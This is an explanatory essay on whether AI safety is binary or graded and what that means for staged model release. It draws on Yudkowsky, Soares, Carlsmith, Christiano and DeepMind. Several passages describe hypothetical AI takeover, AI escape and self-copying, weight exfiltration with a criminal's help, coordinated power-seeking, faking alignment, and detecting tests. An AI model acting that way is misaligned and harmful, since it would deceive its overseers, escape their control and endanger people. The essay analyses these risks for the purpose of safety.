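# Whether AI safety is binary or graded, and what that means for staged release

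## What does it mean to call an AI system safe, and what is staged release?

AI safety is the field concerned with preventing harm from artificial intelligence. Its hardest cases involve large general-purpose models, such as those from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These models learn their abilities from huge quantities of data, so nobody, including the developer, knows in advance everything a new one can do. Before releasing a model, the developer has to decide who gets it and on what terms. One common approach is staged release, in which the developer first limits who can use the model or what it can do, then widens access as evidence comes in.

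Researchers disagree about how much staged release can achieve, partly because they disagree about whether safety comes in degrees. Some hold the yes-or-no view that, for the most dangerous systems, safety is effectively all or nothing, because one failure could be beyond repair. Others hold the graded view that safety does come in degrees and that developers can raise it step by step. The two camps often use the word "safe" to mean different things, and distinguishing those meanings resolves some of the dispute.

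### Risk, and the line drawn across it

In engineering, a product can be called safe and still carry some risk. *Safety aspects* (2014), a joint guide from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) for committees that draft safety standards, defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable" and risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. The first edition had "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm", which means the same thing because ISO/IEC treat "tolerable" and "acceptable" as synonyms. The guide warns that the public misunderstands "safe" as protection from every hazard, when all products keep some risk. It recommends "protective helmet" over "safety helmet", because buyers may take the word "safety" as a promise that nothing can go wrong.

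The tolerable level of risk depends on a society's values, on cost and on what engineers can achieve, so standards committees have to review it as technology improves. Assessors list the likely users, the intended use and the foreseeable misuse, estimate the risk from each hazard, and keep reducing it until it is tolerable.

The definition of risk does not specify how likelihood and severity should be combined. If they are multiplied, a one-in-a-million chance of killing a thousand people equals a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing one person, because each averages a thousandth of a death. Multiplying seems reasonable enough for bridges and toasters, but it is less obviously right for a harm that would leave nobody to learn from it. Much of the case for the yes-or-no view rests on harms of that size.

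Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned of extinction from AI, follows his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky in calling an artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that can match people across most kinds of thinking) safe when the probability that its deployment kills over a billion people is 50% or lower. He does not require certainty or proof, but the system must be powerful enough to be useful, since anyone can build a harmless AI that does little. He sets the threshold this high because he thinks present methods would almost certainly kill nearly everyone, and that almost all of the work lies in bringing the risk down from there. He does not suggest that society should be happy with a 50% risk.

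This definition draws a yes-or-no line on a graded quantity. A 49% chance of catastrophe counts as safe and a 51% chance does not, though nobody could tell the two apart in practice. Soares accepts this because he expects few systems to fall near the line. He compares the problem to a circuit that gives the right answer 51% of the time, which an engineer can usually improve much further. He reasons that anyone who knows enough to reduce the risk from a powerful AGI to 50% probably knows enough to reduce it much more. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the standard way to improve such a circuit is to run it many times and take the majority answer, and a deployment that kills a billion people can't be rerun. The argument therefore depends on the claim about knowledge, which is an empirical bet that risk levels will cluster near the top and the bottom with little in between. If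 they are spread evenly instead, a line at 50% is as arbitrary as a line at 40%.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines safety by an outcome instead of a probability. Being safe means avoiding "loss of control", in which AI systems that act against the wishes of their users and designers become the dominant actors on the planet, with humans sidelined or dead. This outcome is binary except for some borderline cases of partial loss, but how much safety to demand is a matter of degree. The most modest goal is to use the first vastly superhuman systems safely. More ambitious goals are to find methods that also work on the most powerful AI anyone could ever build, or to secure the world against loss of control forever. Carlsmith chooses the modest goal, arguing that safe superhuman help would be the best tool for reaching the others.

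### Fact, evidence and decision

A commenter on *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe*, a post on the AI research site Alignment Forum, compared a metal rod that meets a safety standard for use in a car with the same rod in a world where no such standard exists. Most people would agree that the car is equally safe in both cases, because the metal is the same, but the commenter would still think it quite dumb to fit the rod without the standard.

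The example separates three things that "safe" can refer to: the fact of how the system would behave and what would follow, the evidence that determines how confident anyone can be about that, and the decision whether to use the system. People can agree on one and disagree on another. Suppose two engineers both expect the rod to hold, but one is satisfied by the record of similar rods, while the other wants to see this one carry twice its normal load. They disagree about the evidence. Suppose they then run the test and both conclude that there is a 1% chance of a break. One would now sell the car, and the other would keep it on a closed track. Measuring the rod further would not settle this disagreement, because it is about how much risk a buyer should bear.

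Something similar happened with a real model. Anthropic argued in a risk report that its Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through the automation of research and development. METR (2026), an independent group that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the argument and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. This was a criticism of the evidence, and the risk could still be as low as Anthropic believed.

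The facts about an AI system's safety, the evidence about them and the decision to release the system can each be binary or graded, and they need not match. Humanity either keeps control of its AI systems or loses it, but lesser harms vary in severity. Evidence is nearly always graded. In August 2026, for example, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Staged release is an attempt to make the decision graded too, by adding options between full release and holding back. A person could believe that the final outcome is binary and still favour a graded decision because the evidence is graded. Developers have built tools for basing decisions on evidence, including capability thresholds (levels of ability at which developers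 must, under their own rules, strengthen safeguards or withhold release) and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use).

### Misuse and misalignment

Whether a system is safe also depends on what it is supposed to be safe from. Misuse is when people deliberately use an AI system to do harm. Misalignment is when a system pursues aims, or uses means, that its developers and users did not want. The Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates misuse with a hacker who gets an AI system's help in attacking critical infrastructure. It illustrates misalignment with a system that gives confident answers that pass human checking, even though the system has learned that they are wrong.

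They define misalignment slightly more narrowly than the definition above, limiting it to harm that a system causes "knowingly", though they include harm from a bias that works like an instinct. If the system lacks that knowledge, they call the harm a mistake. For example, an AI agent running a power grid might overload a line because it has no information that the line needs maintenance. They add a fourth category, structural risks, for harm that arises from interactions among many people, organisations and systems, with no single one at fault. Real cases can combine these categories. For example, a misaligned system might enlist a criminal to help smuggle out its own weights, the numerical parameters learned in training that determine what a model does.

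Different dangers call for different protection. A developer can reduce misuse by screening users and limiting what they can access. This does little to prevent harm from misalignment, for which Shah and colleagues suggest treating the model like an untrusted insider at a company, with restricted permissions and constant monitoring. A remedy for one problem can even make the other worse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current methods of aligning models plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. A system that faithfully does what its user wants will also help a user who wants a weapon. They think the conflict is avoidable in principle, but mostly not with current techniques.

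### One model in two settings

Safety engineers usually assess whether a machine is safe for a particular use, rather than in general. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car, which engineers assess for particular roads and speed limits, and calls this "downstream" safety. Work on the most advanced AI models tends to be "upstream", meaning that it looks at what a model could do in any application, such as evading human control or explaining how to make bombs.

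Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that the upstream question often has no answer. Their best example is phishing, the use of deceptive emails to steal passwords or plant malicious software. A phishing email mentions an urgent deadline and asks the reader to click on a link. The malicious content is all on the linked web page, which isn't shown to the model, so the only way to stop a model from writing phishing emails is to stop it from writing emails. They make the same point about biological weapons, since most of what an attacker would ask concerns ordinary laboratory biology. They conclude that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model, for instance in email scanners.

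They allow exceptions for material that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as sexual images of children, which a model should refuse to produce. They also say that their argument is mainly about misuse and applies less strongly to other failures. *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that some protections work best inside the model and others in the surrounding system, and that a blanket rule in either direction is unhelpful. That seems right, and it doesn't contradict the central observation.

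An AI system's safety depends on its filters and its users as well as its weights. In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 went to the general public with filters that send requests on certain topics, such as cybersecurity, to a less capable model. Anthropic set the filters cautiously enough that they sometimes catch harmless requests, and they act in fewer than 5% of sessions. Mythos 5 went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, with the filters lifted in some areas. The two products are not equally safe for everybody, because a power company's staff can use a model's ability to find security flaws to protect the company, while a stranger could use the same ability to attack it.

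The danger from a misaligned AI also depends on its setting. Carlsmith describes a range of ways to lose control. At one end, a rogue AI is confined to a locked laboratory environment, where nobody uses it, and has to break out. At the other, people have already given AI systems control of companies, courts and armies before anything goes wrong. The same bad motives are far more dangerous in the second case. It is harder to say how well any setting can contain a system much smarter than the people overseeing it, and those who see safety as binary doubt that the comparison with cars and power companies still holds for such a system.

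### The steps of release

If a model's safety depends on its setting, each widening of access creates a new setting and reopens the question of whether the model is safe. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) looked at systems announced between 2018 and 2022, including OpenAI's language model GPT-2, which was released in stages. It replaced the choice between "open" and "closed" with six levels of access: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, accessible through a programming interface, downloadable, and fully open. More open release lets outsiders inspect and study more of a system but gives the developer less control over it.

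A year earlier, *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) had explained why hosting a model differs so much from handing it over. A developer who keeps the model file on its own servers can let people use the model in some ways without letting them copy or alter it. Sharing the file but withholding some of the code works less well. Microsoft researchers published a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because its output was often offensive. Users could not run the chatbot unless they found a substitute for the missing code online, and those who did had full use of it.

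The steps that a developer can take today run roughly as follows.

| Step | Who uses the model | What the developer can observe | What it can change or withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Its own staff and contractors | All use, if it keeps and reads the records | Everything |
| Chosen testers | Outside evaluators and researchers, by agreement | Testers' findings, and usually their requests | Everything, before any customer relies on it |
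| Vetted customers | Approved organisations with a stated purpose | Requests from known parties | Filters, abilities, any customer's access |
| General access through an interface | Anyone who signs up | Requests, within the limits of its privacy terms | Filters, accounts, or the whole model |
| Open weights | Anyone with suitable hardware | Little beyond public reports | Later versions only |

Internal use, also called internal deployment, can be the last step of a release as well as the first. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had an internal model it had no plans to release. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) presents a pilot assessment of the AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Having few users does not guarantee strong safeguards. The Next Web reported that for eleven months, until April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological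 weapons did not run on about 133 million chats by its contractors.

The next two steps rely on knowing who the users are. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers can give auditors full access before a release, and that admitting progressively larger groups can reveal faults while few people depend on the model. A developer that vets its customers can also control use without changing the model. In Shevlane's example, a company that does not want its model to diagnose patients can reject applicants who plan to use it that way and leave the model's medical knowledge in place. However, Solaiman observes that the company cannot fully monitor whether approved users share a password or a screen.

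At general access the developer no longer knows most of its users, so guarding against misuse depends heavily on what it may record. With Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic introduced a rule allowing it to keep all traffic for 30 days to defend against misuse and cyberattacks. Customers objected, and with the next versions the company added an alternative that it says gives them complete privacy, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention*. Withdrawal is still possible at this stage and can be quick, but it does not undo what users have already done with the model. Fable 5 came out on June 9, 2026, and within three days a United States government export directive had forced it offline temporarily, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases and Temporarily Suspends Claude Fable 5* (2026).

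Releasing a model's weights openly is different in kind from hosting the model, because the host's controls don't work on downloaded copies. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) list these controls as monitoring use, limiting its rate, investigating abuse, shutting out users, updating safeguards, and discontinuing the model. Earlier tests also lose their value, because they covered the original model and not altered versions. Toh and Jain cite researchers who stripped the safety training from one of Meta's open models for less than $200 of computing. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that well-meaning users can also weaken safeguards accidentally when they adapt a model to their own purposes. Websites that host models can stop casual users by taking a file down, but Bengio and colleagues add that determined users will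 find another copy and that the developer cannot make anyone install a fix.

Publishing a model's weights does not mean everyone can use it immediately. *Beyond Release* (2025) separates release, meaning whether a component is available and to whom, from access, which also depends on whether people have the computers and skills to use it. Most home computers cannot run a very large model, which slows its spread but does not stop a well-funded group. Developers also do not always control when weights become public. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to release the weights afterwards, but they leaked 12 days later.

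## Why do some researchers hold that safety is a yes-or-no matter?

Some researchers treat safety as a yes-or-no matter because they are concerned with a mistake that would leave nobody able to learn from it. Publishing a model's weights by mistake is also irreversible, but people can usually still learn from it. The best-known defender of the yes-or-no view, Eliezer Yudkowsky, expects a superintelligence (an AI vastly smarter than people) to kill everyone if developers build it with anything like present methods.

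Yudkowsky's argument depends on the "first critical try", the first time that people rely on an AI's good behaviour to avoid an unrecoverable catastrophe. In a 2022 list of reasons for pessimism, he accepted that developers can learn many kinds of things from weaker systems. With more powerful ones, he wrote, "we can no longer update on sufficiently catastrophic errors", a passage that Carlsmith quotes in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024). Yudkowsky and Soares made the case at greater length in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and its online supplement, *A Closer Look at Before and After*. Yudkowsky then defended it against critics, using examples from spaceflight and war, in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.

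The argument runs as follows.

1. At some point, developers will build an AI that could disempower humanity if it tried.
2. From then on, people's survival depends on its not trying.
3. If it tries and succeeds, nobody can correct the mistake.
4. The conditions at that point will differ from those of every earlier test, because nobody can safely test an AI that really has the power to disempower humanity.
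5. So the first attempt to build such an AI has to succeed, using methods that nobody has tried under those conditions.

On the yes-or-no view, partial success counts for very little. A safety method that prevents nine of the ten ways a superintelligence might turn on people would not save them if the tenth happened, whereas a spam filter that blocks 90% of spam is still useful.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but it describes only what has to go right and leaves open how likely that is. Carlsmith points out that a sip from a new bottle of water is also a critical try. If the bottle contains a deadly poison, the drinker can't learn from the mistake, yet nobody worries, because poison is so unlikely. The five steps support Yudkowsky's expectation of disaster only if people will not have learned enough beforehand, and most of the disagreement is about that extra premise.

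### Two spacecraft and a line of forts

Yudkowsky disputes the common expectation that developers could fix a superintelligence after switching it on. His example is Viking 1, a spacecraft that NASA landed on Mars in 1976. No engineer could travel there to repair it, so NASA had built it to accept new software by radio. After six years its battery was wearing out, and in November 1982 engineers sent an update to stop the battery from draining too far. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive corrections, including the one that would have fixed the antenna. NASA never regained contact.

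The example supports the point that repair systems can break like anything else, leaving the owner with no means of repair. AI developers depend on such systems when they plan to shut down, retrain or restrict a model that misbehaves. However, the example does not show that these systems are of little use, since Viking 1 worked for six years and a rehearsal on an identical machine on Earth might have caught the error. In one way the comparison understates the difficulty of repairing AI, because the lander was not trying to escape repair.

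The Mars Observer shows the limits of testing beforehand. NASA approved the probe in 1984 and launched it in 1992, at a cost of $813 million. Eleven months later, it went silent three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess is that a valve leaked fuel and oxidiser vapour, which built up in the feed lines during the weightless flight and exploded when the engine restarted. Engineers can test a probe in a vacuum chamber or a centrifuge, but they can't reproduce eleven months of weightlessness on the ground.

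NASA's engineers knew the relevant physics and still missed the fault in the Mars Observer. Yudkowsky thinks AI developers should expect to do worse, because they understand the inside of their models much less well than NASA understood valves and gases. He compares them to medieval alchemists, who had many working recipes but no theory to predict what a new one would do. The Mars Observer is good evidence that careful tests can miss a slow fault, but it doesn't show how often they do, because Yudkowsky chose a probe that failed and others reached their destinations. The loss was also final only for the people who had staked part of their careers on the mission, as he acknowledges, and humanity survived to work out what had gone wrong.

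He aims his third example at critics who say that people will get many tries because AI will improve in many small steps. In 1929, France began building the Maginot Line, a chain of forts along its borders. It drew on the lessons of the First World War and would easily have won the battles of that war. The French command left a gap at the Ardennes forest because it expected a German army to need at least three days, and more probably a week, to get through, which would give France time to bring up troops. In May 1940 the Germans came through quickly, under cover of their air force, and France fell.

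Yudkowsky says that people who infer from many small tries that the whole can be retried too commit the fallacy of composition, assuming that what holds for the parts holds for the whole. A shoe company can redesign a bad shoe several times, but it will usually run out of money only once. Similarly, French soldiers got many tries at fighting German soldiers, and France could survive losing any one of those fights, but it got only one try at the war. The gradual invasion did not help France, because it could not rebuild its defences between the first battalion crossing the border and the second.

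The fall of France is the most useful of the three examples because it shows that a process can be continuous and still move too fast for anyone to learn from it, a distinction people often miss. But it is weak evidence of how likely a single try is to fail, because the German attack was also a single try, and it worked. Low-stakes tests had also revealed France's fatal weakness. Some of its own war games had suggested that Germany might come through the Ardennes, and the failure was that the high command ignored them.

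People sometimes get a hard thing right the first time. Carlsmith gives the example of the moon landing, and explains that engineers manage this by practising in safer settings that are similar enough to the real one. Yudkowsky would agree that it happens, but he thinks the reason is that good engineers only take on projects that should work according to established science. An aerospace engineer would refuse to build a contagious virus that reverses ageing, since nobody knows what a finished one would look like. Yudkowsky puts superintelligence in the same class as the virus. Three stories of failure can't establish this claim, which is about how little people understand AI.

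### Will any AI be able to take over?

The first premise is less certain than it looks. Carlsmith ties the first critical try to a "decisive strategic advantage", the ability of one or more AI systems to disempower humanity if they tried. People usually imagine a single AI with this ability, but Carlsmith thinks it is not obvious that one will ever exist, and that people should work to prevent it. However, he distinguishes four kinds of advantage, and the other three are mostly harder to avoid.

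| Kind of advantage | Who could disempower humanity | Could people avoid it? |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI agent, without help from other AIs | Yes, if the rest of the world stays strong enough relative to each AI |
| Coordination | A group of AI agents that are able to act together | Harder, but people could rely less on AIs to restrain other AIs, and prevent AIs from coordinating |
| Short-term correlation | A group of AI agents that all seek power within a short period, without coordinating | Hardest, because preventing coordination is not enough |
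| Long-term correlation | A group of AI agents that all seek power over a long period, without coordinating | Easier than the short-term kind, because people have time to notice and correct each case |

Carlsmith counts copies of one model as a single agent if they work towards the same ends, so a million copies of one company's AI could count as one agent in the first row.

The natural way to avoid the first kind of advantage tends to create the second. A country might need a superintelligent defender to stop a superintelligent hacker, or its own AI army to resist another one. If only agents B, C and D can hold agent A in check, the four together may be able to overpower everyone else. This doesn't follow automatically, because the four might be unable to communicate without people noticing. People could also rely partly on software that doesn't act as an agent, or on technology whose workings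 they can verify. Still, Carlsmith thinks some group of AIs will probably gain this kind of advantage if development continues without slowing.

The last two kinds don't require AIs to plot together. Suppose one AI escapes from a laboratory and starts copying itself onto computers in one country, and another does the same elsewhere without knowing about the first. If the escapes are six months apart, people may have dealt with the first before the second begins, but they may be overwhelmed if the gap is only a few days. A war or a natural disaster could tempt many AIs to act at once, and so could seeing one AI act.

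Yudkowsky and Soares are unimpressed by the idea of having superintelligences police one another, because people would get only one chance to make that work too. They are right about that, but the scheme does change what has to go wrong for AIs to take over. An AI that could take over alone only has to seek power itself, whereas a group takeover requires every necessary member to join in. Needing several AIs to join in would make a takeover much less likely if AIs tended to fail for unrelated reasons, but only slightly less likely if they shared the same flaws, which they may well do if developers train them all in much the same way.

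There may also be no clear moment when the first critical try begins. Carlsmith notes in a footnote that an attempted takeover succeeds with some probability, so there could be a succession of AIs, each more likely to succeed than the last, with none suddenly gaining the advantage. Developers wouldn't necessarily know that they had reached the dangerous stage. A commenter on his essay went further, arguing that people could gradually lose meaningful control as AI capability grows, without any AI first gaining such an advantage. These points make the first premise vaguer but not much less worrying, because developers who can't tell when the critical try starts can't reserve their greatest care for it.

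### How good would the AI have to be?

If an AI gains a decisive advantage, people's survival depends on how it makes its choices, so one might conclude that its motives would have to be perfect. In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that current methods will give AIs a tangle of strange drives that happen to produce good behaviour in training but would lead to catastrophe in a much more powerful system.

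Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, agrees that strange drives would be disastrous in an AI that people allowed to reshape the whole future as it liked, because even slightly wrong values could produce a worthless world if pursued hard enough. He thinks developers should instead aim for an AI that follows instructions and turns down opportunities to seize power. Such an AI can have odd reasons for behaving well, as long as it behaves well in the dangerous situations it actually meets. He compares it to image classifiers, which make mistakes no person would make but can still be reliable enough for real use, even on pictures unlike those in their training data.

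This gives developers more ways to succeed, but they still have to succeed the first time. Carlsmith says he still worries about whether good motives will hold up in unfamiliar situations on the first try that matters for safety, and that strange motives make this harder to predict. He is more optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares about relying on smarter-than-human AIs with alien drives, but he shares their alarm that anyone would need to.

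Developers might also pass the test by luck. In an earlier essay, Carlsmith imagines a scientist who thinks there is a 10% chance that an experiment near a supervolcano will set off an eruption. The volcano may be incapable of erupting, in which case the experiment is safe whatever the scientist does. Similarly, training may not produce AIs that fake good behaviour to gain power later. In either case, a scientist who doesn't know that the danger is absent shouldn't go ahead.

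The third premise, that nobody could correct the failure, is true by definition if everyone is dead. Critics sometimes reply that they can imagine mistakes with a superintelligence that would not kill everyone. Yudkowsky can too, but he says that this doesn't affect his point. People can learn from those lesser mistakes. If developers catch an AI attempting a takeover and stop it, they learn a great deal and the harm is tolerable. One commenter on his essay put much of their remaining hope in tools for reading what happens inside a model, since developers could use them to catch a plot early and so turn a critical failure into an ordinary one. Another replied that the company would then carry on, for fear of its competitors, and lose control later anyway. Both could be right, because catching a failure gives people a chance to fix the problem but doesn't ensure that they will.

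### Learning something and learning enough

Yudkowsky and Soares divide history into a Before, when no AI is able to kill everyone, and an After, when one or more are. All testing has to happen Before, but its results have to hold After. They compare this to making a co-worker called Bob the dictator of a country. One could first test whether he would abuse his power by making him mock dictator of a town. But the townspeople would be watching him and could still beat him up, and he would have no army, so good behavior there would be weak evidence of what he would do with a real army.

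A researcher could try to test how an AI would act if it could seize power by tricking it into thinking that it has the chance. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI that falls for the trick is less capable than the one they are worried about. They add that being told about a weapon is different from having built one and understanding it in detail. Researchers might instead read the AI's internal states and predict what it would do. But they would need a theory of how its mind changes as it becomes superintelligent, and nobody could have tested that theory in the conditions that matter.

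They compare this to Newton's mechanics, which made excellent predictions for centuries but breaks down at speeds close to that of light. The only warnings were small anomalies, such as a slight discrepancy in the orbit of Mercury. The comparison also supports the other side, because Newton's laws held for moons and planets, far beyond anything he could test by hand. Nobody has yet shown whether moving from today's AI to a dangerous one is more like the extension that worked or the one that failed.

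Paul Christiano, who helped develop the technique of training AI on human feedback, doubts that developers have to carry a method straight from a weak system to a very strong one. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he points out that they can keep training an AI as its intelligence gradually increases. OpenAI has likewise come to describe AI progress as continuous. Christiano accepts that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try. But he says Yudkowsky often confuses this with the claim that people can't learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before then, which he thinks is false. Researchers can study simplified examples of alignment failure, as well as deception before it becomes lethal. Christiano also expects AI to become useful for alignment research before it becomes catastrophically dangerous.

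Christiano thinks there is a good chance that AI systems will deliberately and irreversibly disempower humanity, perhaps in an abrupt coup. Normally, engineers solve a problem because their product doesn't work until they do. But companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so nothing will force them to solve it until it is too late. He thinks this makes the problem much harder for institutions but not so much harder for scientists.

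In the comments on *Irretrievability*, some readers defended Yudkowsky against Christiano's objection. They said he had never denied that people could learn something, and that the question was whether they would learn enough. One of them imagined Alice asking whether she and Bob will sell enough paintings to cover the rent, and Bob complaining that she is downplaying how revenue helps to pay rent, which doesn't answer her question. The defence fits the essay, in which Yudkowsky says that NASA learned from earlier probes and that the Mars Observer would have failed sooner without those lessons. Another commenter thought it fit the 2022 list less well, which is extremely negative about what people can learn from weaker AIs.

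But as another commenter pointed out in the same discussion, the historical examples aren't much help once everyone agrees that the question is about "enough". The two sides disagree about how much of what people learn from weaker AIs transfers to stronger ones, and the essay contains no argument that could settle that. The AI researcher Sam Marks, whose old criticism of Yudkowsky had come up in the thread, agreed. He expects some probability of an irrecoverable catastrophe at each level of AI capability, and thinks that preparation with weaker AIs can substantially reduce that probability. How much preparation helps depends on how long people have, how well they use the time, and how similar the weaker AIs are to the stronger ones.

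Whether something is a "first" try is a matter of degree, because it depends on how similar it is to earlier tries. A commenter from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, illustrated this with rockets. The first launch into orbit, by people who had never reached space, is very much a first try. Sending new astronauts to the International Space Station in a capsule identical to ten that have already made the trip is barely one. He expects at least one critical try with AI to be largely unprecedented. Developers tend to change many things at once in a new model, so it is rarely as similar to the last one as the eleventh capsule is to the tenth. An AI running an entire research programme would encounter ideas that were absent from its testing, and its goals might change as a result. A capable model, unlike a rocket, may also be able to distinguish a test from real use.

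He also describes ways to make a critical try less dangerous. Developers can make it less of a first by running large, realistic tests of very similar situations. They can make it less critical by adding layers of monitoring and backup, and even by paying AIs to cooperate, so that a failure is less likely to be catastrophic. Developers can do more or less of both, which makes safety less of a yes-or-no matter.

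Experiments probably can't fully settle the dispute. Researchers can check whether a safety method that worked on one model still works on the next, and success over many generations would be good evidence for Marks's side. But all these checks would take place Before, so their value as evidence about the final step depends on how much that step resembles the earlier ones, which is what the two sides disagree about.

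### How small risks add up

If there are several critical tries, their risks accumulate. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each new generation of models has a 2% chance of causing an irrecoverable failure. The chance of getting through one generation is 0.98, and the chance of getting through 20 is 0.98 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 0.67. The chance of disaster somewhere along the way is therefore

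1 − 0.98^20 ≈ 0.33, or about 33%.

Each generation looks fairly safe on its own and would easily meet the 50% standard that Soares adopted from Yudkowsky. But after 35 generations, the cumulative chance of disaster would be over 50%.

This calculation assumes that the risk stays at 2% and that getting through one generation doesn't change the chance of getting through the next. Either assumption could be wrong, and the total depends heavily on both.

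| How the risk behaves | Chance of disaster over 20 generations |
|---|---|
| All generations share one possible flaw, which causes disaster at the first or never | 2% |
| The risk starts at 2% and halves with each generation | Just under 4% |
| The risk is 2% each time, independently | 33% |
| The risk starts at 2% and grows by a tenth with each generation | About 70% |

The second row is roughly what people hope for when they expect developers to learn from each model. The fourth is what happens if AI becomes dangerous faster than developers learn. So the argument about how well lessons transfer from one model to the next is also about which row describes the real world.

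The commenter from the AI Futures Project did a similar calculation with much larger numbers. If developers faced only one critical try, with the usual level of optimism, he would give them about a two-thirds chance of success. With two independent tries at those odds, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (2/3)², or about 56%. He then raised his estimate because companies are racing one another, keep their work secret and don't understand their own models well. His final estimate was an 80% or 90% chance of failure if they follow their current plans, and a lower figure overall because governments might agree on rules that slow them down. These are personal judgements, but they show how someone who thinks in probabilities can reach a view close to Yudkowsky's.

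The outcome can therefore be all-or-nothing even though developers can raise or lower the risk at each generation. The yes-or-no view is right that a risk people might accept once can be far too high when they have to take it repeatedly and can't recover from a single loss. To keep the total risk over 20 independent generations to 1%, developers would have to hold the risk from each to about one in 2,000, a fortieth of the 2% in the example.

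## Why do others treat safety as a matter of degree?

People who hold the graded view accept that some failures could be final, but they expect developers to encounter many smaller failures first and to lower the risk of a final one by learning from them.

The best-known argument for treating safety as a matter of degree is in OpenAI's 2025 *How we think about safety and alignment*. OpenAI used to picture AGI as a single moment when its systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. All a developer could do before then was practise by treating weak systems with more caution than they seemed to need. The company now thinks of the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. It concludes that the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. This is the idea behind iterative deployment, in which a developer releases a series of improving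 systems and learns from each.

OpenAI doesn't set the argument out in steps, but it depends on four premises.

1. AI capability rises in small steps.
2. People survive the failures at each step, and notice them.
3. The lessons carry over to the next system.
4. Developers have time to apply those lessons before the next system arrives.

Any of these could fail while the others hold. Developers learn nothing from a fault that nobody notices, and a fix that takes five years is of little use if the next model comes out in six months.

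OpenAI itself qualifies the third premise, calling lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones. It also acknowledges that the risks of some future models may outweigh their benefits, in which case it might limit a model to trusted users, or keep it in-house and release only tools the model has developed.

### How big are the steps?

Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind give the most detailed defence of the first premise, which they call approximate continuity. They expect general capability to rise fairly smoothly as developers put in more computing power, data and research effort. If so, developers can test their safety methods as they go, and prepare for the abilities that could plausibly come next instead of for an AI of unlimited power. Shah and colleagues think it very likely that developers would have missed some major problem if they went in one step from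 chatbots to a system that made all human work obsolete.

Their assumption allows for some sudden jumps in ability, but a model shouldn't go from hopeless to reliable at a task in a single jump. Jumps should also be rare enough for developers to handle with reasonable effort. Each should affect only a narrow skill, because the model's other weaknesses would probably still stop it from carrying out a whole dangerous plan.

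There is fairly good evidence that broad measures of ability can be predicted from models trained with less computing power. Shah and colleagues cite one study that used models trained with a tenth of the computing power to predict scores on large collections of tests, with errors of up to 20 percentage points. Another used a twentieth of the computing power and predicted the average error rate across 17 tasks to within one point. Single tasks are less regular, but Shah and colleagues found only a few cases in which a model went from guessing to more than 90% correct in one generation. One was GPT-3 on a set of mathematical word problems. An error of 20 points is still large for judging whether a model can help someone build a weapon.

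Some apparent jumps come from how researchers score tasks. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a model gets credit only if it completes them all. If it gets each step right 80% of the time, it will finish the task about 1% of the time. At 90% per step, that rises to 12%, and at 99%, to 82%. Steady improvement in the underlying skill therefore produces a sharp rise in the score. Shah and colleagues cite research showing that many such jumps mostly disappear when researchers give partial credit. But they concede that this is only partly reassuring, because people often care about the all-or-nothing result. For example, a cyberattack that gets 19 of its 20 steps right has usually failed.

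Approximate continuity also doesn't guarantee that progress will be slow in calendar time. If AI systems take over much of AI research, research effort could grow enormously, and several years' worth of progress could arrive in a few months without any break in the trend. Shah and colleagues think this is plausible, and they answer that AI would have to do much of the safety work too, so that safety work speeds up as well. This preserves the first premise but makes it depend more on the fourth, because developers would have enough time only if they could automate safety research about as quickly as capabilities research.

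A model can also become more capable after its release. Users sometimes make it much more capable by discovering a new way to prompt it or connect it to other software. Shah and colleagues warn that everyone with access could then suddenly have abilities that the developer never tested. But they also value iterative deployment partly because many users will probably find abilities that the developer missed.

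### Learning from use

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who left in 2024 to start a company called Safe Superintelligence, has moved toward supporting gradual deployment. He first told Bloomberg that the company's first product would be a safe superintelligence and that it would "not do anything else up until then", as GZERO Media reported. He wanted to protect its researchers from commercial competition. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he still saw merit in that plan but said he now placed more importance on "AI being deployed incrementally and in advance". He added, with some hedging, that this might change the company's plans.

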